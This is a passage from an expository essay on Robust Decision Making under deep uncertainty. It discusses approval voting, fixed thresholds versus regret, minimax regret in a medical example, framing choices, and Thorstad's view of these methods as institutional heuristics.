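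These systems can choose different policies. Suppose the members' probabilities for the town's severe state are spread evenly from 10 to 40 percent, and each member considers the other four states equally likely. A has the highest mean for about 61 percent of the members and C for the rest, so A wins under plurality voting. If members approve every policy with a mean of at least €40 million, about 97 percent approve C and 80 percent approve A, so C wins under approval voting.

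The main argument for approval voting is that it prevents similar policies from splitting the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60 percent of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40 percent prefer the tax alone. If two versions with subsidies of different sizes replace the combined policy, its supporters may divide evenly between them. The tax alone then wins a plurality vote with 40 percent, against 30 percent for each version, although nobody has changed their mind about subsidies. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would presumably approve the other too. Mogensen and Thorstad think vote-splitting is at least as serious in policy analysis as in elections, because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

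This argument also leads Mogensen and Thorstad to favour a fixed threshold for satisfactory performance, such as a certain level of national income per person. They want a rule under which a winning policy would still win if another were removed from the list, a condition economists call Sen's alpha. Approval voting meets it only if the standard for approval doesn't depend on what else is on the list. RDM's developers usually define satisfactory performance as low regret, which does depend on the list.

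In the town's table, C passes in all five states and A in four if the council accepts any regret up to 25 million. If somebody then proposes moving the seafront inland, C fails in state 5 and ties with A at four passes. With a fixed threshold of 40 million instead, C passes in four states and A in three, whether or not relocation is an option.

Mogensen and Thorstad's other reason is that a policy can have zero regret even when the outcome is catastrophic. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret. Lempert and colleagues preferred regret because decision makers want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad give this much less weight than protection against vote-splitting.

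With a fixed threshold, no policy gets credit in a future so severe that all of them miss it, even if one would save half the town. Comparing the policies by regret would still put that one ahead.

The comparison with elections is imperfect in other ways too. To count the committee's votes, analysts need some measure of how many members there are, which raises the problem of hidden probabilities again. Some of the usual arguments for approval voting also don't apply. For example, approval voting gives people less reason to vote tactically, but this committee's members are probability distributions, which can't vote tactically anyway.

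Supporters of approval voting also say that it is more likely than plurality voting to elect a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. That candidate is A in the town's case, with the five states as voters. Plurality voting elects A, but approval voting with a threshold of 40 million elects C. Many people would prefer C anyway, because A's two-way victories don't reflect how much it loses in the severe state.

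Mogensen and Thorstad think the strongest obstacle is that some other voting system may be better than both and need no threshold. One candidate is to have each voter score every policy and then add up the scores. In real elections, people can exaggerate their scores, and it is hard to know whether one person's eight out of ten means the same as another's. Neither problem arises in the town, where the model measures every result in euros. If each state's score for a policy is the policy's net benefit in that state, the policy with the highest mean net benefit wins. The voting argument therefore gives the council a reason to prefer satisficing to counting first places, but not to prefer it to averaging.

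### The charge of excessive caution

A council that distrusts averages could use a worst-case rule such as maximin instead. Critics usually object that maximin lets one extreme state outweigh all the others. Mogensen and Thorstad extend this objection to rules that mix the best and worst cases, such as Hurwicz's. These rules are less pessimistic, but they still score an option only by its extremes, so a wall far worse than C in the middle states could tie with C under Hurwicz's rule.

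Minimax regret offers a different way to avoid excessive caution, because a disaster that no policy can prevent doesn't affect the choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that between 50 and 70 percent of patients would survive if doctors only watched them, and between 40 and 90 percent if doctors treated them aggressively. Maximin favours watching everyone, because the worst case is then 50 percent survival rather than 40. But survival could be up to 40 percentage points lower with watching than with treatment, and only up to 30 points lower with treatment than with watching, so minimax regret favours treatment if all patients must get the same care. If patients can get different care, minimax regret can lead to a mixture of the two, as Manski explains for medical treatment.

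If doctors can divide the patients, minimax regret gives the treatment to this share of them:

$$\frac{U_T - L_W}{(U_T - L_W) + (U_W - L_T)} = \frac{90-50}{(90-50)+(70-40)} \approx 57\%$$

Here $U$ and $L$ are the upper and lower limits on survival under treatment ($T$) and watching ($W$). The largest regret then falls from 30 points to about 17. Doctors following maximin would still watch everyone.

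This reasoning assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. The town can't build 57 percent of a sea wall, because the water would come round the end, but it could raise some houses and leave others.

Robust satisficing is less open to the charge of excessive caution because a policy loses only one pass for a dreadful result in one state. Schwartz and colleagues stress that the student is trying to do well enough in many different circumstances, rather than preparing for the worst, which may be impossible to specify. But because a dreadful result counts as only one failure, robust satisficing also favours the wall that collapses. Choosing by the plain mean avoids both problems better here. It rules out that wall, which loses about 5 million on average while the other gains about 45 million, and it still takes account of the other 99 states.

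### Framing the choice

Most of these objections assume that the method should tell the council what to choose. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that it mainly helps earlier, in building the table of policies, states and results that decision theorists usually start with. Helgeson suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in building this table.

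A threshold can help analysts decide what to ask scientists. Helgeson describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston, in which Casey Brown and colleagues required at least a 95 percent chance of fully meeting demand in any year. They worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would push reliability below that level. This divided the possible climates into two groups, too dry and wet enough, so climate scientists would only need to judge the chance of each group. The grouping leaves out detail, because a climate that reduces reliability to 90 percent is in the same group as one that reduces it to 30 percent.

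The groups are less clear-cut when many inputs interact. In a study of southern California's water supply, scenario discovery identified two sets of conditions in which the basic plan tended to fail. But in one set, the plan still met its goal in 39 percent of the runs, and a quarter of all failures occurred outside both sets.

Helgeson also warns that this kind of framing gives one policy a special role, because analysts divide the futures by whether that policy fails. If the town divided its futures by whether the water rises above its moderate wall, the two groups would be little help in choosing between building the high wall and building nothing. Analysts could repeat the analysis for each policy in turn, but decision theorists generally expect people to settle on one description of a problem before they choose.

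### A procedure for institutions

Thorstad proposes that RDM and similar methods are heuristics, procedures that ignore some information to reach good decisions with reasonable effort. He distinguishes a procedure for deciding from a standard that determines which decision is right. Maximising expected utility might be the right standard even if calculating expected utilities is a bad procedure. Similarly, a parent may do more good by acting out of love than by calculating the benefits of each kindness.

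Thorstad gives three reasons why planners don't simply maximise expected utility under deep uncertainty. A full probability model may cost more than an institution can afford, reputable consultants often refuse to build one, and a complicated model can do worse than a simple one if it fits sparse data too closely. Critics also complain that the choice rules, such as maximin, are old. Thorstad replies that much of what is new lies in the earlier steps, such as building models and searching for options.

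He thinks these procedures suit institutions in particular. Governments and large companies have the resources for elaborate analysis, make high-stakes decisions in groups, and, as Thorstad adds in a shorter account, have a greater need to explain their decisions. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (2021), a review of 37 infrastructure studies, lends this some support. It found that the methods were effective for developing plans under a range of deep uncertainties and that some of the plans reflected the institutional setting.

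This account makes the norm easier to defend philosophically but harder to defend empirically, because a heuristic has to work and there is still little evidence that RDM leads to better outcomes. Mogensen and Thorstad add that the failures of older methods don't show that RDM is better than other possible replacements.

Helgeson and Thorstad also do not fully answer the objections to thresholds. If analysts give the council the complete table, the council can see that the wall that passes in 99 states loses 5 billion in the remaining one, and reject it. But the council then has to decide how much a rare disaster should count, which the norm did not settle. This leaves the problem to whoever makes the final choice, which may be appropriate because elected councillors have more authority than analysts to decide what risks a town should take.

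But some of the problem stays with the analysts. If they use a pass rate to cut hundreds of policies to a short list, the council may never see the second wall. Nobody can calculate a mean or a regret from a summary that records only passes and failures, either. Analysts who say that they are only framing the choice should report how badly each policy fails and check whether a different score would have changed the short list.

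### Interest among writers on the long-term future

Mogensen and Thorstad, writing at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, were interested in RDM because decisions about nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology and artificial intelligence could affect people for thousands of years. They had also looked to heuristics in an earlier paper, *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen 2020), which considered how to make even everyday decisions when we may have no idea of their long-term effects. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have discussed the method online. In a thread on *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, one participant favoured using such methods to inform policy, but thought that focusing on wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive.

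These writers may find it easier than the town's council to choose a threshold, since human survival is an obvious one. The pass rate would then be the share of simulated futures in which humanity survives, so it would also show how often the worst outcome occurs. But it would still treat a miserable future and a flourishing one as equally good, as long as people survived in both.
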